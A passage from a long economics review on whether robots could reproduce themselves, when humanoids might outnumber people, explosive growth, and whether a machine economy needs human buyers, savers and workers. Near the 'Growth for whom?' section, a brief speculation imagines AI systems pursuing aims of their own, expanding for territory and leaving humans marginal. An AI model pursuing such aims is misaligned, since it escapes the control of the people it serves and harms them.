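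If robots have a service life of ten years, so that d = 0.10, and if r = 0.08 and K = 0.5, then P is about 0.8 while there are few robots, and the stock shrinks if left alone. But each robot becomes more productive as the stock grows, and P reaches one when exp(0.5a) = 1.25, which gives a = ln(1.25)/0.5 ≈ 0.446, or about 446 million robots. The stock could not reach that size unaided, so people would have to build it up. In the paper's adoption scenario, ordinary manufacturing reaches that number soon after 2044, and the robots would not need help after that.

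Suppose that r = 0.12 and K = −0.5. P starts at 1.2, so even a small stock grows, but every addition makes each robot a little less productive. P falls to one at a = ln(1.2)/0.5 ≈ 0.365, and the stock levels off at about 365 million. It would return to this level after any loss or excess. This robot population could last indefinitely with fewer than one robot for every twenty people alive today.

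Both examples assume strong feedback. The paper's scenarios use values of K between −0.15 and 0.10. Because the critical stock varies inversely with K, a K of 0.05 would raise the first threshold from 446 million robots to about 4.5 billion. Nobody knows the true value of K, or even whether it is positive or negative, because no robot-run production exists to measure.

The paper presents the threshold at P = 1 as its sharpest prediction, and as much more dependable than any date. It is dependable partly because it is close to arithmetic, since any stock grows when additions exceed losses. The exponential form is the real assumption, chosen for simplicity. The single number r also hides a lot by combining mining, power, chips, assembly and software. The paper acknowledges that full autonomy would require machines to run every one of these linked chains without people. Robots that did all their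 own assembly with chips from human-run factories might seem to have a high r, but if the people vanished, r would fall to zero once the chips ran out.

Zaccone and colleagues describe four regimes. In an "externally manufactured" population, people organise the building of the robots. "Android-assisted industrial scaling" begins when humanoids do enough work in factories, transport and repair to affect how much industry can produce, although human-organised production still supplies most new humanoids. A "self-sustaining but saturated" population replaces its own losses and then levels off, like the 365 million robots above. A "self-amplifying, crossover-capable" population has no such ceiling in the model and grows until an outside factor, such as a shortage of energy, limits it. Today's humanoids clearly belong to the first regime. Robotic arms already help to make other robots, as Denain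 and Rivière point out, but the model does not include them.

### When humanoids might outnumber people

Numerical parity, the moment when humanoids equal people in number, is a separate matter. People could reach it with ordinary factories, and a self-sustaining robot population might never reach it. The authors start from about 10,000 humanoids and 8.23 billion people in 2025. Whatever drives the growth, parity requires that

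∫ (gₐ − gₕ) dt = ln(H/A) = 13.62

Here gₐ and gₕ are the yearly growth rates of humanoids and people, and A and H are their starting numbers. The humanoids' growth advantage, added up over the years, has to reach 13.62, which means the number of humanoids per person has to double nearly twenty times. To reach that total by 2050, humanoid numbers would have to grow by 73.5 per cent a year for 25 years. To reach it by 2100, they would have to grow by about 20 per cent a year.

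The baseline is a growth curve fitted to the bank Morgan Stanley's projection of about a billion humanoids in 2050, with growth slowing over time. If growth kept slowing in the same way after 2050, there would be 3.96 billion humanoids and 10.19 billion people in 2100, so humanoids would not match people in number this century.

In the next scenario, robots begin to build robots in 2050, on top of ordinary manufacturing, at a net rate of about 4 per cent of the stock per year. Parity comes in about 2090 without feedback, about 2083 with slightly positive feedback (K = 0.05), and around 2100 with slightly negative feedback (K = −0.05).

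Parity in 2050 requires a case that the paper calls "deliberately extreme". In this case, robots begin to build robots in 2035, when the baseline contains only 13 million of them, and K is 0.10. Robot-run production increases the stock of robots by a net 20 per cent or so a year at first, and by more than 50 per cent a year by the time the stock approaches ten billion.

The date for the negative-feedback scenario, although late, is probably still too early. It comes from a simplified equation that replaces r and d with a single net rate, which negative feedback can shrink but never turn into a loss. In the full equation, a net 4 per cent could mean r = 0.14 and d = 0.10. With K = −0.05, robot-run production alone would then level off at about 6.7 billion robots. The simplified equation only just reaches parity by 2100, so the full one would probably not reach it by then.

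The analysis also covered 4,096 combinations of assumptions, with ordinary manufacturing switched off once robots began to reproduce. In the median case, each robot had to help build 0.178 new robots a year for parity by 2100, before any feedback, or about two over its service life. The number of humanoids in 2025 hardly affected the result. Service life affected it most, which adds weight to Lee's worry about robots that need repair every few days. If robots last five years instead of ten, they have to build twice as fast to keep their numbers level.

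The baseline itself rests on very little evidence. Morgan Stanley had published a detailed path only for the United States, rising from 40,000 humanoids in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050. The paper scales this path up to reach a billion worldwide. Its formula fits the resulting points far better than an exponential or logistic curve does, but the points are not observations. As the paper acknowledges, the fit shows only that the formula can reproduce the scenario. The slowdown that keeps humanoids below four billion in 2100 also comes from that scenario.

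The baseline has about 626,000 humanoids in use in 2030. Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand exploded at the end of 2027. But if robots remain as unreliable as they are now, even the baseline may be too high.

Counting only humanoids is convenient for demography but less useful for judging whether machines are self-sufficient. The count leaves out robotic arms, driverless vehicles and software, and a machine population could maintain itself with hardly any humanoids. A head count also doesn't measure economic output, because a robot that works day and night might do the work of several people. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge this and give a separate condition for when robots' total output overtakes that of human workers, but they had no data to calculate it.

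The model also assumes that robots don't affect the size of the human population. It uses the United Nations' median projection, which peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, whether there are a million humanoids or ten billion. Billions of robots would surely alter incomes, care for the old and perhaps birth rates. According to the paper, nobody yet has the data to tell which way these effects would go.

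### Why output could accelerate

Economists reach the same threshold by different reasoning. In today's economy, machines and workers are complements, so adding machines without workers soon stops being useful. Because economies can accumulate machines but not workers, the supply of workers limits how much the machines can produce.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens in standard growth models when machines become good enough substitutes for people. In the simplest case, with perfect substitution, output is

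Y = AK + BL

K is now the stock of machines rather than the feedback number, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the productivities of machines and workers. In this equation, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output can grow exponentially even if A never improves, because the machines supply the missing labour.

Not all output becomes new machines, however. A technical note by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the growth rate of a fully automated economy as

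g = sq − δ

where q is the yearly output of a unit of machinery, s is the share of output invested in new machinery, and δ is the rate at which machinery wears out. The economy grows only if sq is larger than δ, so sq/δ plays the same part as P. The note gives the example of q = 0.5, which means that it takes two dollars' worth of machinery to produce a dollar of output a year. Suppose that a tenth of the machinery wears out each year. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, it adds 10 per cent, loses 10 per cent and stands still, even though it is fully automated. If it invests half, it grows by 15 per cent a year.

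Growth accelerates if each machine also becomes more productive. In the same example, with half of output invested, doubling each machine's productivity, q, from 0.5 to 1 raises growth from 15 to 40 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek expect firms to put more effort into making machines more productive once a shortage of workers no longer limits what machines can do.

Automated research would add a second loop, in which output pays for research, research raises productivity, and higher productivity raises output. This loop might stop accelerating growth because new ideas get harder to find. Using a published estimate of how quickly this happens in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth would keep accelerating if doubling the stock of machines raised output by a little more than 60 per cent. Standard theory suggests that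 output would fully double when machines can replace every worker, so this condition is not demanding.

Automating research alone is less certain to have such an effect, because people would still be the bottleneck in production. Trammell and Korinek became firmer about the effect of automating production as they revised their review, which the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026. In the 2023 version, they wrote that self-replicating capital "typically" speeds up growth and lowers the labour share. In the September 2025 revision, they called a dramatic rise in growth a robust result and noted that automated research might not bring about the transformation by itself.

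They also show that rapid growth can begin once machines can replace people in making machines, even if restaurants and nurseries still depend on human staff. In another of the models they review, rising wages eventually lead to full automation, as long as somebody could build a machine for every job at some fixed cost, because higher wages make each machine worth building. This partly answers the suggestion that firms may never automate the last 1 per cent of tasks because people do them more cheaply, but it works only if wages for those tasks keep rising.

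In some of these models, output reaches infinity at a finite date, as does the stock in the equation of Zaccone and colleagues when K is positive and the stock is past its threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this cannot happen in practice by distinguishing doubling time from generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. A stock that doubles every second and one that quadruples every two seconds have the same doubling time, but their generation times are one and two seconds. If each round multiplies the stock by more than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. But reaching infinity at a finite date would take infinitely many rounds, which a minimum generation time rules out. The paper is mainly about training successive AI models, but the argument applies at least as well to factories.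 Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at the fastest, and usually two years or more in the West. Machines might shorten that considerably, but not to zero. Growth can still accelerate for a long time under such a limit.

### How fast machines could double

The most detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. He replaced human labour with robots and chips, which industry also has to make. He then applied John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when all its industries have to supply one another.

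Binder estimates that a machine economy could double in size about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build things. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods to people. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive would change little, because they are a small part of total output. Giving up fossil fuels would push the doubling time towards two years. Binder argues that today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output, most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, and there would be no one to staff extra factories.

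These figures are for an economy that is already fully automated, and getting there would take longer. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double for the first time, and that electricity generation would double in about four years and again two years later. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

A doubling every year means continuous growth of about 69 per cent. If machines last ten years, each would have to help build nearly 0.8 new machines a year, which gives a P of about 8. In Zaccone and colleagues' scenarios with net growth of 4 per cent a year, P is roughly 1.4 and doubling takes about 17 years. Ten million robots would need ten doublings to match the human population, which would take a decade at the faster rate and more than a century at the slower one. Binder's yearly doubling is based on records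 of real production, whereas the 4 per cent is only an illustration. But his calculation assumes that machines can already do all the work of physical production, which Lee doubts will happen soon.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a financial argument to reach a similar conclusion. The best humanoids cost about $100,000, and the paper estimates that one able to do a person's work would earn back its price in less than six months. If the owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the robot population could double within months. This is weaker evidence than Binder's because the return depends on current human wages, and robots would compete with one another for the same work as they multiplied. Owners also can't buy more robots than factories can make. The paper presents its figure as an estimate of initial growth, when factory construction is not the limiting factor.

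The paper also cites biology as a guide to what is physically possible. Some duckweeds double their mass in less than two days, and one bacterium is reported to double in under ten minutes. These organisms show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they do it with a tiny set of parts and a ready supply of nutrients, which is very different from copying a chip factory.

Denain and Rivière looked at what happened in existing industries when demand suddenly rose. American output of fighter planes had been growing by 25 per cent a year before the Second World War, and nearly tripled each year during it. Production of artillery shells in the United States and Europe had been flat before the war in Ukraine, then grew by about 70 per cent a year. So people have doubled the output of complicated goods in a year or less, but only for a few products at a time, and by taking workers and materials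 from the rest of the economy. A machine economy would have to double everything at once, including power stations, which nobody has yet done.

### Bottlenecks and replies

Economists usually call growth explosive if it is about ten times faster than normal, or more than 30 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure. In one of their calculations, the computing hardware for an AI worker as capable as an average American costs about $15,000. Saving a fifth of output would then be enough for explosive growth, even without technical progress. They assume software as efficient as the human brain, and count the cost of computing but not of robot bodies.

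A common objection is that some essential task will resist automation. If production needs inputs in fixed proportions, the slowest-growing input limits overall growth, a point that goes back to the economist William Baumol's work on services such as live performance. Binder replies that automation frees workers to do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and he thinks AI would probably have mastered the last tasks by then. The arithmetic is sound if people can change jobs and locations freely. But a former accountant can't quickly learn to maintain lithography machines, and many of the jobs Lee has in mind are scattered across remote mines and cable ducts. Retraining and moving people would take time, so growth would probably be slower than Binder's figure suggests, though still very fast by present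 standards.

An economy that grew twentyfold in this way would still not be self-sufficient, because it would stop if the people vanished. Explosive growth could therefore come before self-sufficiency. Machines could also become self-sufficient without explosive growth, as in the example of the robot population that levels off at 365 million.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives another reason why explosive growth could begin before people become dispensable in every task. In its model, machines learn each task from data generated as people and machines work. Automation may be rapid at first, but with a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people declines more and more slowly. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for instance, going from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take nine times as long as reaching 10 per cent had taken. People keep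 these tasks because machines do them inefficiently and computing power is better used elsewhere. When capital can also accumulate, growth still becomes explosive, while wages stagnate in the long run.

Natural resources are a different sort of bottleneck, because retraining workers cannot create more land. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today, and they doubt that a hard limit will bind in the foreseeable future. But even a mild limit would mean that machines could no longer drive growth for ever simply by multiplying, and long-run growth would again depend on technical progress. If resources kept a 5 per cent share of income, technical progress of 1 per cent a year would support growth of about 20 per cent a year.

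Some object that even if robots are capable enough, buyers may prefer goods and services from people, and governments may forbid the robots. Buyers' preferences could hold down growth in total income, but would do little to slow the building of steelworks. Regulation is the more serious possibility. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that it could prevent explosive growth, but think this would generally require lasting worldwide agreement, despite strong incentives to break it.

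Nothing in the economic data yet suggests that machines have begun to multiply by themselves. Trammell and Korinek reported in 2025 that machines and labour are still complements, growth is not rising, and the supply chains for robots and computers show little evidence of explosive growth. They add that if automated research sets off the change, these figures may give almost no warning. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. The paper's model is about cognitive work, so it has little bearing on whether robots will build robots.

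Data on the robots themselves would be more direct evidence. Zaccone and colleagues recommend measuring how many robots the world makes and retires each year, how many hours they work, what resources they use, and what share of the work of making robots is done by other robots. Most current counts cover only shipments. A rise in shipments could mean that P is approaching one, or only that people are building more robots.

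## Whether a machine economy needs human buyers and savers

Even if robots could build more robots, someone would have to order and pay for them. People now buy most of what the economy produces, and their savings fund new factories through banks and pension funds. Automation that took away people's wages might therefore seem to remove the customers and funding it depends on.

### Who will buy the products?

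The usual worry about customers is that if automation ends wages, people won't be able to buy what companies produce, and companies can't keep producing things that nobody buys. On this view, companies will have to stop automating or find a way to get money back to people. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, recalls that even Henry Ford understood that his assembly-line workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford.

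Automation may not end wages. Even if it does, the argument fails in the long run, because people can have money without earning wages and companies can sell to customers that are not people.

An industry might sell goods worth £100 million a year and pay £60 million of that in wages. If machines replace all the workers and sales hold up, some of the £60 million goes to the firms that supply the machines and electricity, and the rest goes to the owners as profit. Across a whole economy, the value of what firms produce equals the incomes that people and firms receive from producing it, so there is always enough income to buy the output. Automation changes who receives that income, so factories would make fewer of the things that wage earners buy and more of what the new recipients want, such as yachts or power stations.

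Rushkoff describes how AIs might be the customers. They would earn money by doing jobs for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and processing power. The companies' owners would have no reason to care whether their customers were human. He attributes this vision to technology billionaires and doubts it will happen, because he thinks today's AI is more likely to end in a market correction.

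The pseudonymous blogger cousin_it (2026) calls the customer argument a fallacy in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*. Nobody gets rich by feeding lions, however much they eat, because lions give so little in return. A seller values a customer for what the customer can offer in exchange. An AI company that uses electricity and does useful work is as good a customer as a person who eats food and does useful work, and a better one if it does more work with the same resources. Owners might not need to sell anything, since robots could build the billionaires' yachts, as one reader commented under the post.

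This undermines a hope that often goes with the customer argument, that businesses will have to support a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) to keep their customers. A company that gave people £100 to spend on its products would get the £100 back, but it would no longer have the products. In practice it would get back less than £100, since people would spend some of the money elsewhere. Higher wages can still pay for themselves if they attract better workers, but not once machines have replaced those workers. Owners may have other reasons to support people, such as laws, votes or decency.

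### A slump along the way

Total income may be enough to buy everything produced, but the people who receive it may not spend it all. Workers spend most of their pay, while owners tend to save more of their profits. If those savings sit idle instead of paying for new machines, firms can't sell everything they make. The argument that a machine economy needs human customers could therefore hold for a time, while automation is moving income from workers to owners.

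Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model of how this might happen. A number of identical firms, N, sell the same product. Each can replace a worker who earns w with a machine that costs c, which saves it s = w − c. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales by

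ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All the firms share this loss equally, so the firm that lays off the worker loses only ℓ/N. It gains from replacing the worker whenever s is larger than ℓ/N, but the industry gains only if s is larger than ℓ.

Suppose a worker earns £100 a day and a machine does the job for £60. Displaced workers recover a quarter of their pay, and workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the industry's product. Each layoff saves a firm £40 and costs the industry £60 in sales. With ten firms, a firm that automates alone loses only £6 of those sales, so it gains £34 overall. But if all ten automate, each is £20 worse off for every job it has replaced. Each firm would still choose to automate whatever the others did, because keeping its workers would not protect it from the sales lost through other firms' layoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms cannot escape it by foreseeing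 the outcome. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole £60 loss itself.

In the same model, Ford would recover little of the profit it shared with its workers. If one of the ten firms shared an extra £1 of profit, the workers would spend 80p of it in the industry, and only 8p would come back to that firm.

The result does not mean that automation always defeats itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a case with many competing firms, in which each further job is harder to automate than the last. Suppose a machine costs 30 per cent of a wage, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, and workers spend half their income in the industry. The firms then automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits, so they would still automate half of those jobs if they could agree among themselves.

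Spending by owners reduces the problem. If owners spend a fraction h of their profits on the industry's product, each layoff reduces demand by ℓ − hs instead of ℓ. To keep layoffs from reducing sales in the example with ten firms, owners would have to spend £60 for every £40 they saved through layoffs, which is impossible. In the milder case, spending half of what they saved would be enough, at least in the simplest version of the model.

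The model covers only one industry and one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is plausible for shops and restaurants, but the model leaves out what happens to the money that firms pay for machines or that owners spend outside the industry. Much of it would go to chip factories, builders and power companies, whose sales would rise. The model also holds constant the fraction of lost pay that displaced workers recover, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this fraction would rise over time as workers retrain and new occupations emerge.

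According to the paper, the sign to look for is falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors. Layoffs had not been large or fast enough to test this when the paper appeared in March 2026. Such a slump could be deep and would probably slow the building of robots. But it would end once the new recipients of income spent it, so it would not show that a machine economy permanently needs human customers.

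### An economy with no households

John von Neumann worked out in 1932 how an economy could grow with no consumers in the usual sense. In von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the English translation of the paper, industries make goods out of one another's goods. Some process i uses an amount aᵢⱼ of good j and produces an amount bᵢⱼ of it, and xᵢ is the scale on which the process runs. The economy can grow by a factor α each period if, for every good j,

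α Σ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢⱼxᵢ

with the sums running over all the processes. In words, this period's output of each good has to cover what the larger economy will need as inputs next period. The economy expands if the largest possible α is above one and contracts if it is below one, as *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) sets out.

In a hypothetical economy with two goods, making one unit of energy uses up 0.2 units of energy and 0.4 machines, and making one machine uses up 0.3 units of energy and 0.1 machines. Making one of each therefore uses up 0.5 of each, or half of what is produced. If the economy starts with 100 of each, it can double every period, to 200 of each, then 400, then 800, without any person consuming anything.

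The producers are each other's customers. Suppose that a unit of energy costs £4 and a machine costs £3. After the first period, the energy producers have 200 units of energy. To double their output, they need 80 of those units and 160 machines. They keep the 80 units and sell the other 120 for £480, the price of 160 machines. The machine makers have 200 machines and need 40 of them, along with 120 units of energy. That leaves them 160 machines to sell, so both markets clear without any households.

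Peskin's lecture notes, *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (2019), point out that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. Each process spends its income from sales on the inputs for its next round of production. At the prices above, both industries turn every £1 of inputs into £2 of products. Von Neumann proved more generally that if owners reinvest everything, the economy grows by the same factor as money lent at interest.

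People can take a share without stopping the growth. If they take a quarter of the first 200 units and 200 machines, 150 of each remain, and the next round produces 300 of each instead of 400. The economy then grows by 50 per cent a period, and so does human consumption. If they take half, the economy stops growing, and if they take more, it shrinks. In this example, profit is the half of output that production doesn't use up, so taking a quarter of output means consuming half of profits. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* gives the general rule that the growth rate equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of profits that owners save. Here the interest rate is 100 per cent and owners save half of profits, so the economy grows by 50 per cent.

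Whether this economy can grow depends on how much energy and machinery production uses up. If each process needed twice as much of both, the economy would use its entire output to stay the same size, and more customers would not help it grow.

Von Neumann's model included workers, but they consumed only the necessities of life, which he counted as inputs to production. The mathematics stays the same if electricity for robots replaces food for workers. Korinek's machine-only economy is possible in principle for the same reason.

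Some of von Neumann's other assumptions are harder to accept. He assumed that doubling the inputs always doubles the output, and that natural resources and labour are available in unlimited quantities. Robots might make labour nearly unlimited, but not land, so the example holds only until a fixed resource runs short.

### Growth for whom?

Von Neumann's model leaves out people's preferences, so it can't be used to judge whether anyone would want an economy like this, even if one is possible. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* points out that modern growth theory usually adds a measure of how much people value present and future consumption. An economy that produced only energy and machines forever would score zero on this measure.

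Owners who cared only about their own consumption might still let such an economy grow for a while. Suppose that one owner takes a quarter of output every period, and another takes nothing for three periods and a quarter after that. In the fourth period, the first owner takes about 169 units of each good and the second takes 400. By then, the second owner has consumed almost as much in total as the first, and is far ahead from the fifth period on. Theorists have proved that under fairly general conditions the best plan for consumption stays close to the path of fastest growth for much of the time. But these owners would build the economy to consume its output eventually, so they would have no reason to build one that never delivered anything.

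Somebody would have to want growth for another reason. An owner might want power or security, and a government might want to stay ahead of a rival. AI systems might have aims of their own, or carry on with old instructions after everyone who benefited had gone, like the machines in Campbell's "Twilight". cousin_it imagines AI companies that use resources, sell goods to one another and grow in order to own more territory. A few people might run some of these companies, but competition would force those companies to behave like the fully automated ones. In this picture, humans live like small animals around a huge factory, and can offer its owner nothing worth as much as the water they need.

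cousin_it thinks this is the most likely future, but the post offers only a short argument for it. The part about competition has some force. After five periods, the two-good economy is 32 times its original size if its owners reinvest everything, and less than 8 times if people take a quarter of the output. If the larger economy can outbid or overpower the smaller one, owners who consume will lose ground to owners who don't. If property rights hold and the smaller economy has secure land and energy, they can go on consuming in peace.

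If AI systems have no aims of their own, running them is worthwhile only if it gives some human something they want. In that sense a machine economy would still need people. But a few owners who wanted to consume a great deal would be enough, and none of them would need to earn a wage.

### Paying for the next factory

Someone also has to save the money that finances the machines. The growth formula for a fully automated economy, g = sq − δ, takes the share of output invested, s, as given, but in a real economy s depends partly on how much workers save. If automation reduces wages, it may reduce the saving that pays for more automation.

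Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a draft dated 6 October, ask when automation could do without workers' savings. They divide income by its source. Some goes to human labour, some to physical capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, and some to what they call artificial labour, meaning AI systems and robots that do people's work. Artificial labour resembles labour in production, but owners can buy more of it, as they can with any other capital. The "breakaway surplus" is

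B = σₖYₖ + σₘYₘ − R

where Yₖ is the income from physical capital, Yₘ is the income from artificial labour, and σₖ and σₘ are the fractions of each that the recipients save. R is the least investment that will maintain the whole system and extend automation to new tasks at a given pace. Automation breakaway occurs when B is not negative, because saving from capital and machine income then covers the bill without any saving from wages.

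Suppose output is 100, required investment is 25, and owners save half of all non-wage income. At a labour share of 60 per cent, non-wage income is 40 and owners save 20, which is 5 too little. At a labour share of 40 per cent, non-wage income is 60 and they save 30, which is 5 more than required. Breakaway comes at a labour share of 50 per cent, where owners save exactly 25.

People still do much of the work at breakaway, and production would stop if they vanished. Reaching breakaway therefore doesn't show whether machines are self-sufficient. Machines might also do nearly all the work while further automation still relied on workers' savings. The result also depends on the pace of automation used to calculate R, which Edhan and Hellman take as given. A slower pace would make breakaway easier to reach. They do not estimate how close any actual economy is to breakaway.

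Breakaway can still happen even if further automation makes the economy poorer. In the model, automating more tasks raises output only if there is enough artificial labour relative to human labour. If robots are scarce, spreading them over more tasks takes people off work they were doing more productively. But automation also moves income from workers to owners, and breakaway depends on the owners' share.

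An economy at the threshold might have output of 100, a labour share of 50 per cent, and owners who save exactly the required 25. If another round of automation lowers output to 96 and the labour share to 40 per cent, workers' income falls from 50 to 38.4, while non-wage income rises from 50 to 57.6. Owners, still saving half their income, now save 28.8, so breakaway holds as long as the required investment has risen by no more than 3.8. Total income has fallen by 4, with workers losing 11.6 and owners gaining 7.6.

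An economy can also reach breakaway and then lose it. In the model's simplest version, the cost of automating at a steady pace is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do, so it is ten times higher when they do 1 per cent of tasks than when they do 10 per cent. If the pace doesn't slow as the remaining tasks run out, the cost can outgrow the owners' saving. This is the financial counterpart of the difficulty that lunar factory designers had with their last few per cent of parts.

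### What breakaway means for workers and owners

Workers' incomes may rise or fall under breakaway. In the model, adding artificial labour always increases non-wage saving, but its effect on workers is mixed. It helps them by raising total output and hurts them by taking over some of the work. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily artificial labour can replace people. Workers' incomes fall if this elasticity is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income, and rise if it is below.

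If physical capital receives a third of income, more artificial labour raises workers' income when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3, and lowers it when the elasticity is above 3. Suppose artificial labour already earns half of all labour income, human and artificial. With an elasticity of 2, 10 per cent more artificial labour would raise workers' income by about 0.8 per cent. With an elasticity of 5, it would lower their income by about 0.7 per cent. Owners would have more to save in both cases.

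Automation shrinks the range of tasks that need people, but AI makes people more productive at the tasks that remain, and growth in the rest of the economy can make those tasks more valuable. Over a longer period, workers' income depends on whether these two gains outpace the loss of tasks. If the range of human tasks shrinks by 5 per cent a year and the gains together add 6 per cent, labour income keeps growing even as automation nears completion. If the gains add only 3 per cent a year indefinitely, labour income falls towards zero.

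Jobs may disappear later than tasks, because a job needs a person as long as any of its essential tasks does. If every job had ten essential tasks, and machines had taken over 90 per cent of tasks at random, about 65 per cent of jobs would still need a person. At 99 per cent, fewer than a tenth would. Edhan and Hellman show that the average income in the surviving jobs could stay the same or even rise while total labour income shrank towards zero. But automation isn't random. Firms may well automate all of a job's tasks at once, and jobs would then disappear sooner.

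Edhan and Hellman also ask how long investors would choose to use workers' savings if they didn't have to. If outside money costs more to raise than retained profits, and if changing the source of funds quickly is expensive, investors should start relying less on workers' savings early, because they expect wages to decline. The shift could therefore begin before wages had collapsed, while those savings were still worth having.

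None of this makes machines independent of human owners. Non-wage income still belongs to somebody, and today that is almost always a person or an organisation that people control. When a pension fund reinvests dividends on behalf of retired nurses, for example, the model counts this as saving from capital income. Owners can also choose to save less. With a labour share of 40 per cent, if they saved 40 per cent of their income instead of half, their saving would fall from 30 to 24 per cent of total income, and breakaway would fail. Owners therefore have real power over the pace of automation, as long as they keep control of what they own.

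### When lost savings starve investment

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) reaches a much gloomier conclusion about saving. In its model, smart machines replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation then starts work in an economy with less capital and less skill, which pushes its wages down further. Each generation may be worse off than the one before until the decline eventually levels off.

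More output can lead to less investment. Suppose output is 100, the young earn 60 and save a third of that, or 20, and the old spend everything they have. Better machines raise output to 110 but cut the wages of the young to 45. The old now have 65 to spend, and saving falls to 15, so the next generation inherits a quarter less capital.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about people who lose good jobs to machines and can no longer afford what the machines produce. Under the right conditions, a larger supply eventually lowers demand and leaves everyone worse off. This claim differs from the customer argument because it covers several generations, longer than a basic slump in spending would last. An earlier summary of the paper makes the two sound alike by describing smart machines that "undermine their customer base".

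These models differ from Edhan and Hellman's mainly in who saves. In two-period models, people usually save from their wages when young and spend their savings when old. Nobody saves out of non-wage income, so σₖ and σₘ are zero and breakaway can't happen at any labour share. This understates how much real owners save, since companies reinvest profits without paying them out and rich people leave large fortunes to their heirs. But Edhan and Hellman hold the saving rates fixed, which may overstate saving if owners spend a larger share of their wealth as they get richer.

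The fear of a slump and the fear of too little investment also conflict, because sales collapse if owners spend too little and investment falls if they spend too much. Both problems could still occur at different times, or even together if owners used their money to bid up the price of land and other existing assets instead of buying products or building factories.

In this line of research, the young are harmed only under some conditions. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds harm more likely when people save little, when consumers readily substitute machine-made goods for human-made ones, and when workers depend heavily on traditional capital. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots make people poorer in the long run, while large ones make them richer. Both *Robots* and Sachs and Kotlikoff's paper find that redistribution between generations could leave every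 generation better off.

A shortage of savings might be a greater danger if robots are good enough to lower young people's wages but not much more productive than the equipment they replace. In von Neumann's arithmetic, growth equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of profits that owners save. If machines return 5 per cent a year, owners who save a tenth of their profits produce growth of only half a per cent. If machines could double every year, as in Binder's estimate, the same owners would produce growth of about 10 per cent.

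## Human wages and the price of land and energy

An old argument holds that machines able to do all human work would eventually push wages below the cost of staying alive. Employers wouldn't pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. Machines also use land and energy, which people need to live, so the prices of both would rise as machines multiplied. If wages did fall that low, people with no savings, shares or land would have to live on what others provide.

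Suppose that a machine needs 500 units of energy to do a year of someone's work, and that feeding, housing and warming her for that year takes 800. She can still find a job, because it is worth paying her up to 500 units, so unemployment might be low even though wages don't cover what people need to live. She has to get the remaining 300 or more units from something she owns or from other people.

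### What a replacement costs

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) describes how machines would limit wages in *We Won't Be Missed*. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the world's computing power will keep growing without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of computing power.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work increases or its price keeps rising. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. He calls other work accessory, meaning the economy can grow without limit while the amount of this work stays the same and its price stays modest. His suggested examples are handicrafts, live performance, fine dining and possibly academic economics.

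Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back a growing economy. People can still do some of it, but they only add to what the machines produce. If all workers are alike, output becomes

Y = A(Q + CH)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the number of workers, C is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. An extra worker adds AC to output, so in a competitive market the wage is AC, the value of the computing power that the worker saves. Accessory jobs pay less than this. Machines leave them alone only because so many people are available that using scarce computing power there would be a waste.

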